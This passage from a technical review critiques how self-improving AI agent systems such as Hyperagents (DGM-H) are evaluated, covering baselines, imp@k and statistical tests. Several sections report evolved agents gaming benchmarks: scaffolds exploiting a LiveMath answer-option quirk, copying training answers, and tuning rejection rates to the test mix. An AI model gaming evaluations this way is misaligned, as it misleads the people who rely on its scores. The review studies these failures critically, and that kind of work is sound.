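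Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower median to the complexity of these rules and their sensitivity to settings. The four agents from the earlier example show how sensitive UCB can be, and a rule with five or six terms like UCB's can go wrong in many more ways. With $c = 1$ and unscaled scores, agent D, which scores 0.20, ranks second and agent A, which scores 0.60, ranks last. If the scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, D ranks last.

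The experiment's design probably also made good rules hard to find. A version's score doesn't measure the quality of its selection rule, which affects results only through the later versions it helps produce. Control passed to the newest agent regardless of its score, so a good rule could lose control as soon as a child from another lineage joined the archive. A further experiment could separate these problems from weaknesses in the rules themselves by freezing one agent-written rule and using it from the first iteration, as the handwritten formula was.

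## Testing whether tasks are done better

The best score in a run's archive is probably partly due to luck, so in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues scored the chosen versions on held-out tasks. They also compared the DGM-H with variants that each lacked one component, which is a good model for similar tests.

### Five runs of every method

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, always starting from the same agent. A run lasted 80 iterations in coding and 100 in a joint experiment on paper review and robotics. They then tested the agent from each run that had the best validation score, or the best training score in domains without validation tasks.

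They report the median of the five test scores with a 95% bootstrap interval. To calculate the interval, they drew five of these scores at random, allowing repeats, and noted the median. They did this 1,000 times and kept the range that held the middle 95% of the medians.

With five runs, that interval is the range from the worst run to the best. The median of a random draw equals the worst score when that score comes up at least three times in five, which happens in about 5.8% of draws. The interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it still includes the worst score, and the same is true of the best. Readers can therefore recover the scores of the worst and best runs from the published intervals.

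### Coding

On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM-H with the same models, task split and number of iterations as the original DGM. The DGM-H's median score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, with runs between 0.231 and 0.280. The DGM's score had risen from 0.142 to 0.307. The DGM-H gained slightly more but started lower, and none of its five runs reached the DGM's final score. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the two results comparable. The DGM-H improved by a similar amount without the DGM's diagnosis step, which people had written specifically for coding.

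The DGM-H's score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the 50 training tasks and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark. Overfitting explains at most part of the final agent's lower score on the full benchmark. The full benchmark is evidently harder, since the first agent, which had not been picked by any selection rule, also scored lower on it.

### Paper review and robot rewards

The component-by-component comparison covers the other two domains. It includes the version with a fixed meta agent, the original DGM, DGM-custom (the DGM with a diagnosis step rewritten by hand) and a variant without an archive, in which each new version replaces the previous one.

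Zhang and colleagues used the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, as the handmade solution for paper review. The reviewer's prompt contains a conference's full review form and an instruction to reject a paper when unsure. For robotics, the handmade solution was a simple default reward function.

| Method | Paper review: median (worst–best run) | Robot reward design: median (worst–best run) |
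|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-custom | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Handmade solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

A median of 0.0 means that at least three of the five runs ended at zero, so up to two could have scored higher. One run without an archive reached 0.560 in paper review.

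The first agent scored 0.0 because of a format failure, so the rise to 0.710 overstates how much better the grader became at judging papers. In one run, a grader that accepted 94% of papers was right 52% of the time, so about half the papers must actually have been accepted. A program that always answered "accept" would score about 0.5. On that estimate, about 0.5 of the gain could come from giving valid answers alone, and only the remaining 0.2 requires judgement. A repeat of the experiment should include the first agent with its answer format repaired as a further baseline.

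The test set has only 100 papers, so a score of 0.71 has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The range across runs does not include this error because every run used the same papers. The DGM-H's median lead over the handmade reviewer is eight papers, and its worst run scored below that reviewer. The score also measures only agreement with past conference decisions, so a reviewer could score well and still write useless reviews.

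### The jumping-robot test

The robotics domain has a more demanding held-out test. The task agent reads a description of a goal and writes a reward function in Python. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a simulated four-legged robot to maximize that reward, and the evaluator measures how well the trained robot achieves the goal.

During the search, the goal was always to make the robot walk forward at a set speed, but in the test it was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. A memorised walking reward doesn't help with this, so the agent has to write a new reward without having practised the task.

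The obvious solution, also the handmade one, rewards the height of the torso at every moment. A robot trained this way stands as tall as it can and scores 0.348. Jumping takes the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which temporarily lowers the reward. A good reward function must therefore encourage movements that lower the torso at first but let it go higher later.

Zhang and colleagues report that the DGM-H's agents almost always produced jumping, while those from DGM-custom often got stuck at standing. The scores fit this description. DGM-custom's median is exactly the score for standing, and the best runs with a fixed meta agent and without an archive also got that score. But the DGM-H's median is only 0.024 higher, so it is hard to tell from the scores alone that the robots behave differently. The share of trained robots that jump would be a useful second measure.

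This is better evidence of generalisation than a new sample of papers from the same conferences. But it is a single test task, which each agent attempted six times, so it can't show how often the agents would handle other new goals.

### What five runs can establish

Zhang and colleagues report that the DGM-H beat the original DGM, the fixed meta agent and the variant without an archive in both domains, with $p < 0.05$. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the runs of two methods and ranks the differences by size. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, giving $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns for five pairs. The strongest possible result, with every difference in the same direction, has these p-values:

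$$p_{\text{one-sided}} = \frac{1}{32} \approx 0.031, \qquad p_{\text{two-sided}} = \frac{2}{32} = 0.0625$$

An exact two-sided test with five pairs can never give a p-value below 0.05, so the reported values must come from a one-sided test or an approximation. The usual normal approximation gives about 0.043 for the same data, but it is unreliable with so few pairs. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researchers chose the direction beforehand. Readers should check which version a paper used before relying on a result just under 0.05.

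The published test also pairs runs, although nothing connects the third run of one method with the third run of another. An unpaired test suits the design better and gives stronger evidence here. In both domains, the DGM-H's worst run beat the best run of each of these three baselines. If two methods were equally good, complete separation in either direction would occur in 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so $p \approx 0.008$. The DGM-H does have an advantage over these baselines on these tasks, even though the published test is a weak way to show it.

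DGM-custom's results overlap with the DGM-H's in both domains, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods. Five runs are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference, so this result doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

### How strong the baselines are

The fixed meta agent's median of 0.0 in paper review is surprising, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the edits and had 100 attempts. Even the best run scored only 0.130, far below the score for always answering "accept". Most of that agent's answers were probably still invalid.

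One likely cause is the first meta agent's prompt, which does not mention the past results. The DGM-H started with the same prompt but could improve on it, so the comparison is a fair test of whether editing the meta agent helped, though it is weak evidence on whether the DGM-H beats a well-designed fixed procedure. DGM-custom is closer to such a procedure because its handwritten step receives the score report and a log every time, and it did much better. Another useful baseline would keep the meta agent fixed but tell it where the results are and what format the evaluator expects.

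The variant without an archive also lacks selection, because each new version becomes the next parent however bad it is. A greedy loop, like the one tested with the DGM, would separate the effect of the archive from the effect of selection.

The models are another reason to be careful with the absolute scores. In the coding experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and o3-mini solved the tasks. GPT-4o graded the papers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and other self-improving systems have since passed 90% on Polyglot using newer models. A newer model might make better edits, but it might also leave less for a scaffold to improve, so the gains in *Hyperagents* might be larger or smaller with newer models.

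### Equal numbers of attempts

Zhang and colleagues matched the methods by number of iterations, not by computation, so a later paper grader could score higher because it makes more model calls per paper. An engineer could add the same computation without self-improvement by asking the initial grader several times and taking a majority vote. Using more computation to answer each task is called test-time scaling.

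Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches with the same number of attempts. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves in a command-line terminal, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method had five attempts per task:

- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts and picks one.
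- *Sequential refinement* makes each attempt after reading about the previous one.
- *Harness evolution* uses one attempt per task in each round and rewrites a scaffold shared by all the tasks. The rewriting procedure, from a system called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), is fixed.
- *Harness scaling* rewrites the scaffold separately for each task.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across the three models. In the middle column, the agent had no access to the tests used to grade its solutions. In the last column it had access, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

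| Method | No tests available | Tests available, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution came last among the four methods in both columns. With tests available, its best scaffold solved 69.7% of the tasks on a single attempt, only 2.1 points more than the initial scaffold. Most of the rise to 79.0% therefore came from allowing five attempts.

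The strongest argument for harness evolution is that a scaffold, once improved, can be reused on any number of tasks, whereas sampling multiplies the cost of every new task by five. This argument holds only if the improvement carries over to new tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them using 10 more and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a point or two, but it would have detected a large one.

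Wang and colleagues suggest that a scaffold can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve. They therefore also tried long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to discover how each game works, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with sequential refinement and 77.5 with harness scaling. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2, respectively. The agents wrote tools that the initial scaffold lacked, for comparing successive frames and marking routes.

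Wang and colleagues' agent rewrote its scaffold for the game it was playing, so their experiments do not show that a scaffold improved on one game helps with another. They also did not test a hyperagent. But their results show that the control missing from *Hyperagents* could matter. The DGM-H's best paper-grading agent should be compared with a repaired version of the first one that makes the same number of model calls.

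### Dividing a gain into its causes

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, propose a way to estimate how much of a gain comes from extra computation and how much from overfitting. Let $H_0$ be the initial scaffold, $\hat{H}$ the evolved one and $S$ the score. They build two further scaffolds. One, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, gives the initial scaffold as much computation as the evolved one uses. The other, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$, is the evolved scaffold without any edits that exploit quirks of the benchmark. The gain then has three parts:

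$$S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0) = \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}} + \underbrace{S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

A language-model agent flags suspicious edits, and a person reviews them. Because they can miss some, the share of the gain attributed to overfitting is a lower bound, and the rest is an upper bound on general improvement.

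Ding and colleagues applied this to three fixed-procedure systems, including AHE. In the 21 combinations of system, model and benchmark with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. These shares depended heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain usually remained after subtracting both.

Held-out tests did not always expose the overfitting. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, many questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer in all 21 training questions that contained it, and all three systems learned to choose it. The test questions had the same flaw. One evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 test questions that included this option, but only 22 of the other 71.

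Paper review has a similar weakness, because the training and test papers come from the same conferences in the same mix. One hyperagent's stored notes included a target of rejecting 55–65% of papers. This target can raise the score on the benchmark's held-out papers, but would mislead the grader at a conference with a different acceptance rate. Testing the final grader on papers from such a conference would show how much of its skill depends on the benchmark's mix of papers.

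### Hyperagents against other systems on images

In *VISIONSI*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (November 2026) independently compared ten self-improvement methods, including hyperagents, using four small models that answer questions about images. The questions covered five domains, such as driving scenes, satellite images and phone screens. Each domain had 150 questions for improvement and 210 for testing. The table gives the mean accuracy of five of the methods over the 20 combinations of model and domain. GEPA, the only one of the five not discussed so far, rewrites prompts under a fixed procedure.

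| Method | Improvement procedure | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RRSI | Fixed | 59.6 |
| GEPA | Fixed | 58.7 |
| ADAS | Fixed | 57.1 |
| Hyperagents | Editable | 56.0 |
| DGM | Partly editable in the original | 54.1 |

Hyperagents did slightly better than the DGM but worse than the three methods with fixed procedures. RRSI beat Hyperagents in 14 of the 20 combinations. Jin and colleagues classify RRSI as recursive because its accepted scaffolds and edit history influence later proposals, but its procedure for making those proposals never changes.

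This is evidence that an editable meta agent does not help everywhere, but it is a weak test of the DGM-H's design. Jin and colleagues stored the task instructions and the meta agent's instruction in one editable document, so a hyperagent could not write itself new code, such as the performance tracker that appeared in the original experiments. The small models also made their own edits, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the edits in the paper review and robotics experiments. STOP had already shown that weak models can damage an improver they can edit. Each combination had only one run, so differences of two or three points are hard to interpret.

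Jin and colleagues also checked whether higher accuracy meant that the agents used the images better. With the smallest model, Hyperagents gained 6.1 points over the initial scaffold. When the researchers blurred the images heavily, 3.6 points of that gain remained, so much of it did not depend on seeing the images clearly. Some evolved scaffolds contained answers copied from the training questions.

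Changing the feedback had a larger effect than changing the improvement method. Jin and colleagues added credit for pointing to the relevant part of the image and gave separate instructions for groups of similar questions. Hyperagents' mean accuracy rose from 56.0% to 68.3%, while the best and worst methods in the table differ by only 5.5 points. The additions required extra computation before and after the search, so the two accuracy figures come from unequal compute budgets. Even so, a builder whose hyperagent has stopped improving should examine what the evaluator rewards before redesigning the meta agent.

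## Testing whether the improver itself got better

An agent's task scores can rise throughout a run even if its meta agent never improves, because each round starts from the code that earlier rounds produced. Scores can also level off while the meta agent is improving, because the remaining errors are harder to fix. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) therefore sets separate criteria for better task results and for a better update procedure.

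The DGM-H's lead over the version with a fixed meta agent is better evidence, because it shows that editing the meta agent improved results within those runs. But the meta agents may have learned only tricks for paper review and walking robots, not a better way to improve agents in general. To test this, an experimenter can take a meta agent from its run, freeze it, and measure how much it improves an unfamiliar agent in a fixed number of attempts.

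### Improvement at k

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues call this measure improvement@k, or imp@k. It depends on a meta agent $M$, a starting task agent $A$, a set of tasks $T$ and the surrounding loop $G$, which manages the archive and chooses parents. $M$ modifies $A$ and its descendants until it has made $k$ new agents, which form the set $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$. Writing $S$ for the score, the definition is

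$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M, A, G, T) = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} S(A', T) - S(A, T)$$

$M$ makes every edit, as in the version with a fixed meta agent, so the result reflects $M$'s skill and not its successors' skill.

Suppose a maths grader starts with a test score of 0.50, and the meta agent makes three new versions that score 0.48, 0.57 and 0.55. By the formula, imp@3 is 0.57 − 0.50 = 0.07.

In their text, Zhang and colleagues describe a slightly different procedure, which picks the version with the best validation score and reports its gain on the test tasks. If the third version had the best validation score, the result would be 0.05. This is better than the formula because the highest of many test scores is partly luck. If 50 versions all had a true accuracy of 0.50 and made independent errors on 100 tasks, the best of them would score about 0.61, and the formula would give a gain of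 0.11 where there was none. The published results use the procedure in the text, and anyone who reimplements the measure should do the same.

The measure also gives equal weight to all gains, although raising accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than raising it from 0.0 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and use imp@k only to compare meta agents that start from matched conditions and get the same number of attempts.

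### Moving the meta agents to maths grading

Zhang and colleagues had kept one domain, grading Olympiad mathematics, out of the earlier runs. In this domain, a task agent built on the model o4-mini reads a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines. It then grades the proposed solution as incorrect, partial, almost or correct, worth 0, 1, 6 and 7 points respectively. The agent's score is the share of 100 test solutions on which its grade matches that of human experts.

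The test used the hyperagent with the highest growth score from each of the five DGM-H runs on paper review and robotics. It froze each hyperagent's meta agent and allowed it to make 50 modifications. The initial meta agent and agents from the DGM-custom runs were allowed the same number.

| Frozen meta agent | Surrounding loop | imp@50: median (worst–best run) |
|---|---|---|
| First meta agent | DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |
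| First meta agent | DGM-H | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| From DGM-custom runs | DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.010) |
| From DGM-H runs | DGM-H | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The worst run with a meta agent from the DGM-H gained far more than the best run with any other meta agent. All the task agents started at or very near zero, so the differences in the table do not come from unequal starting scores.

The DGM-custom comparison is harder to interpret because its agents worked inside the DGM's loop, where a handwritten step decides what each edit should do. Their failure could be due to that step rather than to poor editing. Running the same agents in the DGM-H's loop, where they would have to choose their own edits, would separate the two explanations.

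### Testing the meta agent and the task agent separately

A transferred hyperagent also includes its old task agent, whose code might be a better starting point than the bare first version. Zhang and colleagues therefore transferred each part alone by undoing every stored edit to the other part. The table gives imp@50 for each of the five source runs.

| Transferred part | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Median |
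|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The transferred meta agent did as well with the bare task agent as with its own. This is the best evidence in *Hyperagents* that the improver itself got better. The "neither" and "meta agent only" rows share the same loop, starting grader and number of attempts, so only the meta agent differs.

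Run 1 is an exception to the pattern for task agents. Its task agent helped the first meta agent reach a gain of 0.56, slightly more than the weakest result with a transferred meta agent. Starting code can evidently make a weak improver look strong, so a test of imp@k needs the same starting code, not just the same starting score. The split between task agent and meta agent may also be imperfect, because it goes by file and some files, such as a shared tool, could serve both.

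### How much of the gain is the answer format

The figure of 0.630 overstates how much the graders' judgement improved. The first maths grader scored 0.0 because, like the first paper grader, it did not reply in the required format. One maths grader contains notes by the DGM-H with an estimate that about 35% of solutions are fully correct. A program that always answered "correct" would therefore score about 0.35, which is more than half of the reported gain. Fixing the format could account for even more of the gain, since o4-mini can presumably grade better than that program once its replies are in the required format.

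Repairing the format still tests an improver, and the first meta agent failed to do it in 50 attempts. But the skill may simply be looking at past results, which the first meta agent's prompt omits and evolved meta agents add to their own. If this explains most of the transfer, the DGM-H found a general and useful practice that an engineer could have added in one sentence.

Two further experiments would show how much more the meta agents had gained. One would add that sentence to the first meta agent's prompt and measure imp@50 again. The other would start every meta agent from a grader that already returns valid grades, so that only better grading could raise the score.

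### Improving a grader that already works

Zhang and colleagues came close to the second of these experiments when they combined a transferred meta agent with a handmade grader, ProofAutoGrader, although the meta agent could keep changing during the run. The resulting grader, BetterGrader, graded only three more of the 100 test solutions correctly than ProofAutoGrader did. They therefore also tested both graders on the full benchmark, where BetterGrader's accuracy was 0.601, compared with 0.561 for ProofAutoGrader.

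ProofAutoGrader tended to mark solutions as entirely right or entirely wrong. BetterGrader recognised 43 of the "almost" solutions, up from 13, and 72 of the "partial" ones, up from 47, but its success rate on fully correct solutions fell by 6 points from 91.7%. The average size of its errors hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175, partly because confusing "almost" with "correct" is an error of only one point out of seven.

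BetterGrader's prompt also shows how edits can accumulate. One line describes the "almost" grade as rare, at about 5% of solutions, but a later edit tells the model to give that grade whenever it doubts that a proof is perfect. The published figures imply that the full benchmark contains 162 "almost" solutions, roughly one in six, so the 5% estimate was far too low outside the sample that produced it.

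The full benchmark includes the 200 training and validation solutions that guided the edits, so the gain on it was not measured entirely on unseen tasks. A score on only the remaining solutions would be more informative. The experiment also lacks a control in which the first meta agent starts from ProofAutoGrader. Without that control, the experiment shows that the DGM-H can improve a good handmade grader, but not that the transferred meta agent was responsible for the improvement.

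### The weaker evidence for compounding

Improvements compound if the gains from each run make the next one more productive. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM-H on maths grading for 200 iterations, starting either from the transferred hyperagents or from the first agent.

| Starting point | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.610 | 0.510–0.680 |
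| Transferred hyperagents | 0.640 | 0.550–0.720 |

The difference is three solutions in a hundred and is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that small gains can still matter, because gains get harder to achieve as scores rise, but this does not make the difference easier to tell from chance.

Comparing these runs with the frozen meta agents gives another reason for caution. The frozen meta agents produced graders scoring 0.630 after 50 modifications. The meta agents that could keep improving themselves ran for four times as many iterations and ended at 0.640, so any gains from further self-editing in the new domain barely affected the final score. They may have had little room left to improve, since the handmade grader scored only 0.670 on the same solutions. A domain where scores can keep rising for longer would be a better test of compounding.

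Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may explain why progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and propose generating new tasks as the agents improve. Wen finds that, across the field, some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has shown this improvement reliably speeding up.

### What the meta agents wrote into themselves

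Zhang and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to general-purpose features that the hyperagents added to their own code. These include:

- a routine that reads past result files and puts a success rate into the meta agent's prompt;
- a performance tracker that stores each version's score, domain and date, and compares the average of the latest five scores with that of the five before;
- a memory tool that saves notes under named headings for later versions to look up;

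- a set of reusable prompt templates.

An engineer might well add the same things, but some of the published code works less well than its comments suggest. The routine for "recent" results takes the last ten files Python lists, which are not guaranteed to be the newest. The performance tracker treats all versions as one sequence, although consecutive versions in an archive can have different parents, so its trend can rise because the loop chose a stronger parent, even if the latest edits did no good.

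### Generations 55, 64 and 66

The memory notes from one run show these features in use. They cover three versions of the paper grader, which the hyperagent refers to by generation.

| Generation | Accuracy | Share of papers accepted | Correct on accepted papers | Correct on rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | 96% | 8% |

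According to the first note, generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, and generation 64 was the best balanced. The note's proposal was to combine generation 55's critical reasoning with generation 64's balance. According to a second note, written twenty minutes later, generation 66 had become far worse because of over-correction in generation 65.

A third note, three minutes later, describes a fix. The new prompt would list specific reasons to reject a paper and treat borderline cases as rejections. The target is 62–64% accuracy with 55–65% of papers rejected.

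The notes are more useful than a list of scores. Accuracy alone would not have shown whether generation 66 was too harsh or too lenient, but the recorded acceptance rate of 94% showed that it was too lenient.

Other conclusions in the notes are weaker. Generations 55 and 64 differ by two papers out of 100, which is well within chance, so calling either one more accurate means little. The conferences had rejected only about half of the papers, so a target rejection rate of 55–65% would make the grader too harsh again. Zhang and colleagues describe the planned repair but do not report the next version's score, so the notes do not show whether the repair worked.

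### Why logs do not identify the useful feature

The logs show which features a successful meta agent had, but not which of them helped. Several features appeared in the same lineages, so their effects are mixed together. A feature may also influence no edits and still be inherited because the version containing it scored well for another reason. The component test does not show which features helped either, because it removed all the edits to the meta agent at once.

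Removing one feature at a time would give a clearer answer. An experimenter could delete the memory tool from a transferred meta agent and measure imp@50 again. Adding only that tool to the first meta agent would show whether it helps on its own. The two results could differ, since the tool may be useful only when another routine supplies accurate results to store.

Such tests use fewer tokens than the original runs. At the published rates, 50 modifications use about 16.5 million tokens, and grading 100 maths solutions for each new version adds about 5.5 million. Five runs of one condition would use about 110 million tokens, and removing each of five features in turn, with five runs each, would use about 550 million.

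### Giving the optimiser a memory

In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers with and without a memory, the kind of controlled comparison that is missing for the DGM-H's notes. They first improved a harness on one benchmark, then continued on another benchmark or with another model. In each round, a proposer wrote five candidate edits and a selector chose among them. The memory grouped past edits by the problem they addressed and stored the reason, expected result and actual result for each.

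The main experiment used ten harnesses from independent runs on a coding benchmark. Yu and colleagues continued improving each one on a newer benchmark, once with the memory and once without it. The version with the memory finished higher in 9 of the 10 pairs, by an average of 2.36 points ($p = 0.003$). Both runs in a pair started from the same working harness and had the same number of rounds and candidates, so an answer-format repair or better starting code can't explain the difference.

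The record of results seems to matter more than the list of problems. When the benchmark changed, the full memory beat continuation without memory by 2.43 to 4.35 points in six settings. A memory with only the problems scored between 1.82 points below and 2.40 points above no memory. Except for the ten pairs, each condition had a single run, so the individual figures are less certain.

History was especially useful after a change of model. On office tasks, a harness that had evolved with Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68.41 when used with Gemini 3.8 Flash, below the unimproved harness's 73.89. Further optimisation raised the score to 73.42 without the history and 84.75 with it, plausibly because an optimiser can safely remove an old edit if it has a record of why the edit was made. Inherited history did not always help, however. In a chain of successive Gemini models, a fresh start scored 0.8 points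 higher than inherited history with the newest model, Gemini 4 Argon.

People wrote the proposer's instructions, the selector's instructions, and the rule for updating the memory, and all three stay fixed during a run. By the test used for the other systems, this is a fixed-procedure loop with a growing record. The experiment therefore shows that a good record of past edits makes a fixed improver more effective. It supports the idea that memory helped the DGM-H's meta agents, although those agents wrote their own, cruder memory.

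*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the improver's experience in another way. It adapts a harness to each task but starts the next task from the original harness, carrying over only a library of earlier harnesses and lessons. Libraries from longer searches led to better edits on later tasks, and a library from one office benchmark helped on another. The instructions for each stage and the rule for accepting changes stay fixed here too.

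### Rewriting a robot agent's method text

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, went further and let a system rewrite its proposer's instructions. The agent controls a simulated robot arm and may call its model only 14 times per task. A proposer studies failed attempts and rewrites the rules and facts that the agent reads. It follows a *method text*, about a page of advice on how to analyse failures and write rules, which a *meta-proposer* can rewrite.

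To compare two method texts, Yang and Xu start new improvement runs from the same harness and count how many tasks the resulting harnesses complete. This test follows the logic of imp@k but evaluates the method text instead of the meta agent.

In the first attempt, all three rewritten methods did slightly worse than the original. The meta-proposer had filled them with instructions for operating this robot arm, such as how high to hover above an object. Such advice can help with the current tasks, but it belongs in the agent's rules and does not make the proposer better at finding rules. Yang and Xu therefore added a filter that rejects any method that names the robot's tools, parts or movements.

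With the filter in place, the system adopted one rewrite, which instructed the proposer to group failures by the kind of model call they wasted, fix the most common cause first and state how many calls each rule would save. Harnesses built with it completed 112 of 144 attempts, compared with 83 for the original method. But the original, with almost the same wording, had completed 117 in the first run, so one bad baseline run accounts for much of the apparent gain.

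As a planned check for this, Yang and Xu ran each method three more times and tested the resulting harnesses on two sets of 99 attempts at unfamiliar kinds of task.

| Method text | Completed in set 1, by run | Completed in set 2, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42, 82, 42 | 33, 72, 33 |
| Rewritten | 79, 84, 66 | 81, 75, 58 |

The rewritten method looks more reliable, because all three of its runs improved the harness, while two of the original method's three runs kept the starting harness. But the original method's one successful run did about as well as the best runs of the rewritten method. A permutation test, which counts how often a random split of the six runs would give a difference at least this large, yields one-sided p-values of 0.15 and 0.10. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

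The rewritten method also failed a safety criterion that Yang and Xu had set beforehand. One of its harnesses let the arm touch the table in two attempts, while the original method's harnesses never did. Two contacts do not show that the new method is less safe, because better harnesses attempt more grasps within the 14 calls and so have more chances to hit something. Still, the contacts are a reason to measure the side effects of what an improver produces, as well as the scores, when testing it.

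### Faster improvement or a better final result

AIDE², a system that Weco announced in July 2026, had a more direct test. Its outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that does machine-learning research. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese-language review of self-improvement research, describes a run of 100 rounds over eight days. The system rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and kept seven successively stronger versions. On three benchmarks outside the run, the resulting agent beat one that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years. Noqta also reports this comparison.

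Those results concern the inner agent, and the outer agent did not rewrite itself. Weco then put an improved inner agent in the outer role and compared it with the earlier improver. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the new improver reached good results sooner, but its final results were no better. iCompaas, a software company, quotes Weco's conclusion that the new version "is not asymptotically better". Weco therefore claims that AIDE² improves itself more efficiently than people can improve it, but not that it has become a better improver.

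Whether the new version counts as better depends on the number of attempts, $k$. The faster improver would have the higher imp@k when $k$ is small, but the two would be equal when $k$ is large. The hyperagent experiments have a similar pattern. Frozen meta agents from earlier runs reached 0.630 on maths grading within 50 modifications, while a DGM-H run from the first agent reached 0.610 within 200. Reporting imp@k for several values of $k$ can distinguish a faster improver from one that produces better agents. A builder with a small budget may only need a faster improver.

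Each test covers only the part of the improver that differed between the conditions. The table lists those parts and the main ones that stayed the same.

| Test | What differed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM-H transfer | Meta agent's code | Model, parent selection, scoring | imp@50 of 0.62 against 0.0 |
| Self-improvement memory | Record of past edits | Proposer's and selector's instructions, model | 2.36 points higher on average |
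| Harness² | Library of harnesses and lessons | Stage instructions, decision rule, model | Better edits on later tasks |
| Robot method text | Proposer's method | Meta-proposer, filter, acceptance rule, model | Higher totals, not significant over runs |
| AIDE² | Agent in the outer role | Hidden scores, evaluation budget | Faster, but no better in the end |

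## Separating better edits from selection and chance

The best score in a run can rise even if the improver has no skill, because the loop makes many edits and builds on the ones that happened to work. To find out whether an improver makes good edits, we have to examine all of them, including those the loop discarded.

### How selection alone can raise scores

Suppose every edit is equally likely to raise an agent's score by 6 points or lower it by 6, so the average edit achieves nothing. In each round, the loop makes two children from one parent and keeps the better one. At least one child beats the parent in three rounds out of four, so the average change per round is

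$$0.75 \times 6 - 0.25 \times 6 = 3 \text{ points.}$$

Ten such rounds add 30 points, as much as the DGM gained on SWE-bench. The final agent is better, but the gain comes from the evaluator and the selection rule, since the editor could have been making random edits.

A single round of selection may achieve little. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scored 96 edits to a coding scaffold four times each on 16 tasks. The top-scoring edit solved 82.8% of 100 unseen tasks, compared with 81.2% for the unmodified scaffold. A search that built on earlier edits, using the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, reached 85.1%. These differences are small for 100 tasks, but they fit the idea that selection works mainly by accumulating gains over many rounds.

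### Did edits repair the failures that prompted them?

An editor that learns from a failure should repair that failure more often than others. Rong He tested this on the DGM's public logs. The DGM usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random as the target and bases the edit on it. Suppose a parent failed 20 tasks and its child solves 3 of them. If the choice of target had no influence on the edit, the target would be as likely as any other failed task to be among those 3, so its chance of repair would be 3/20. Adding up these chances over all edits gives the number of repaired targets to expect if the choice had no influence. The method resembles a 1943 experiment in which the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

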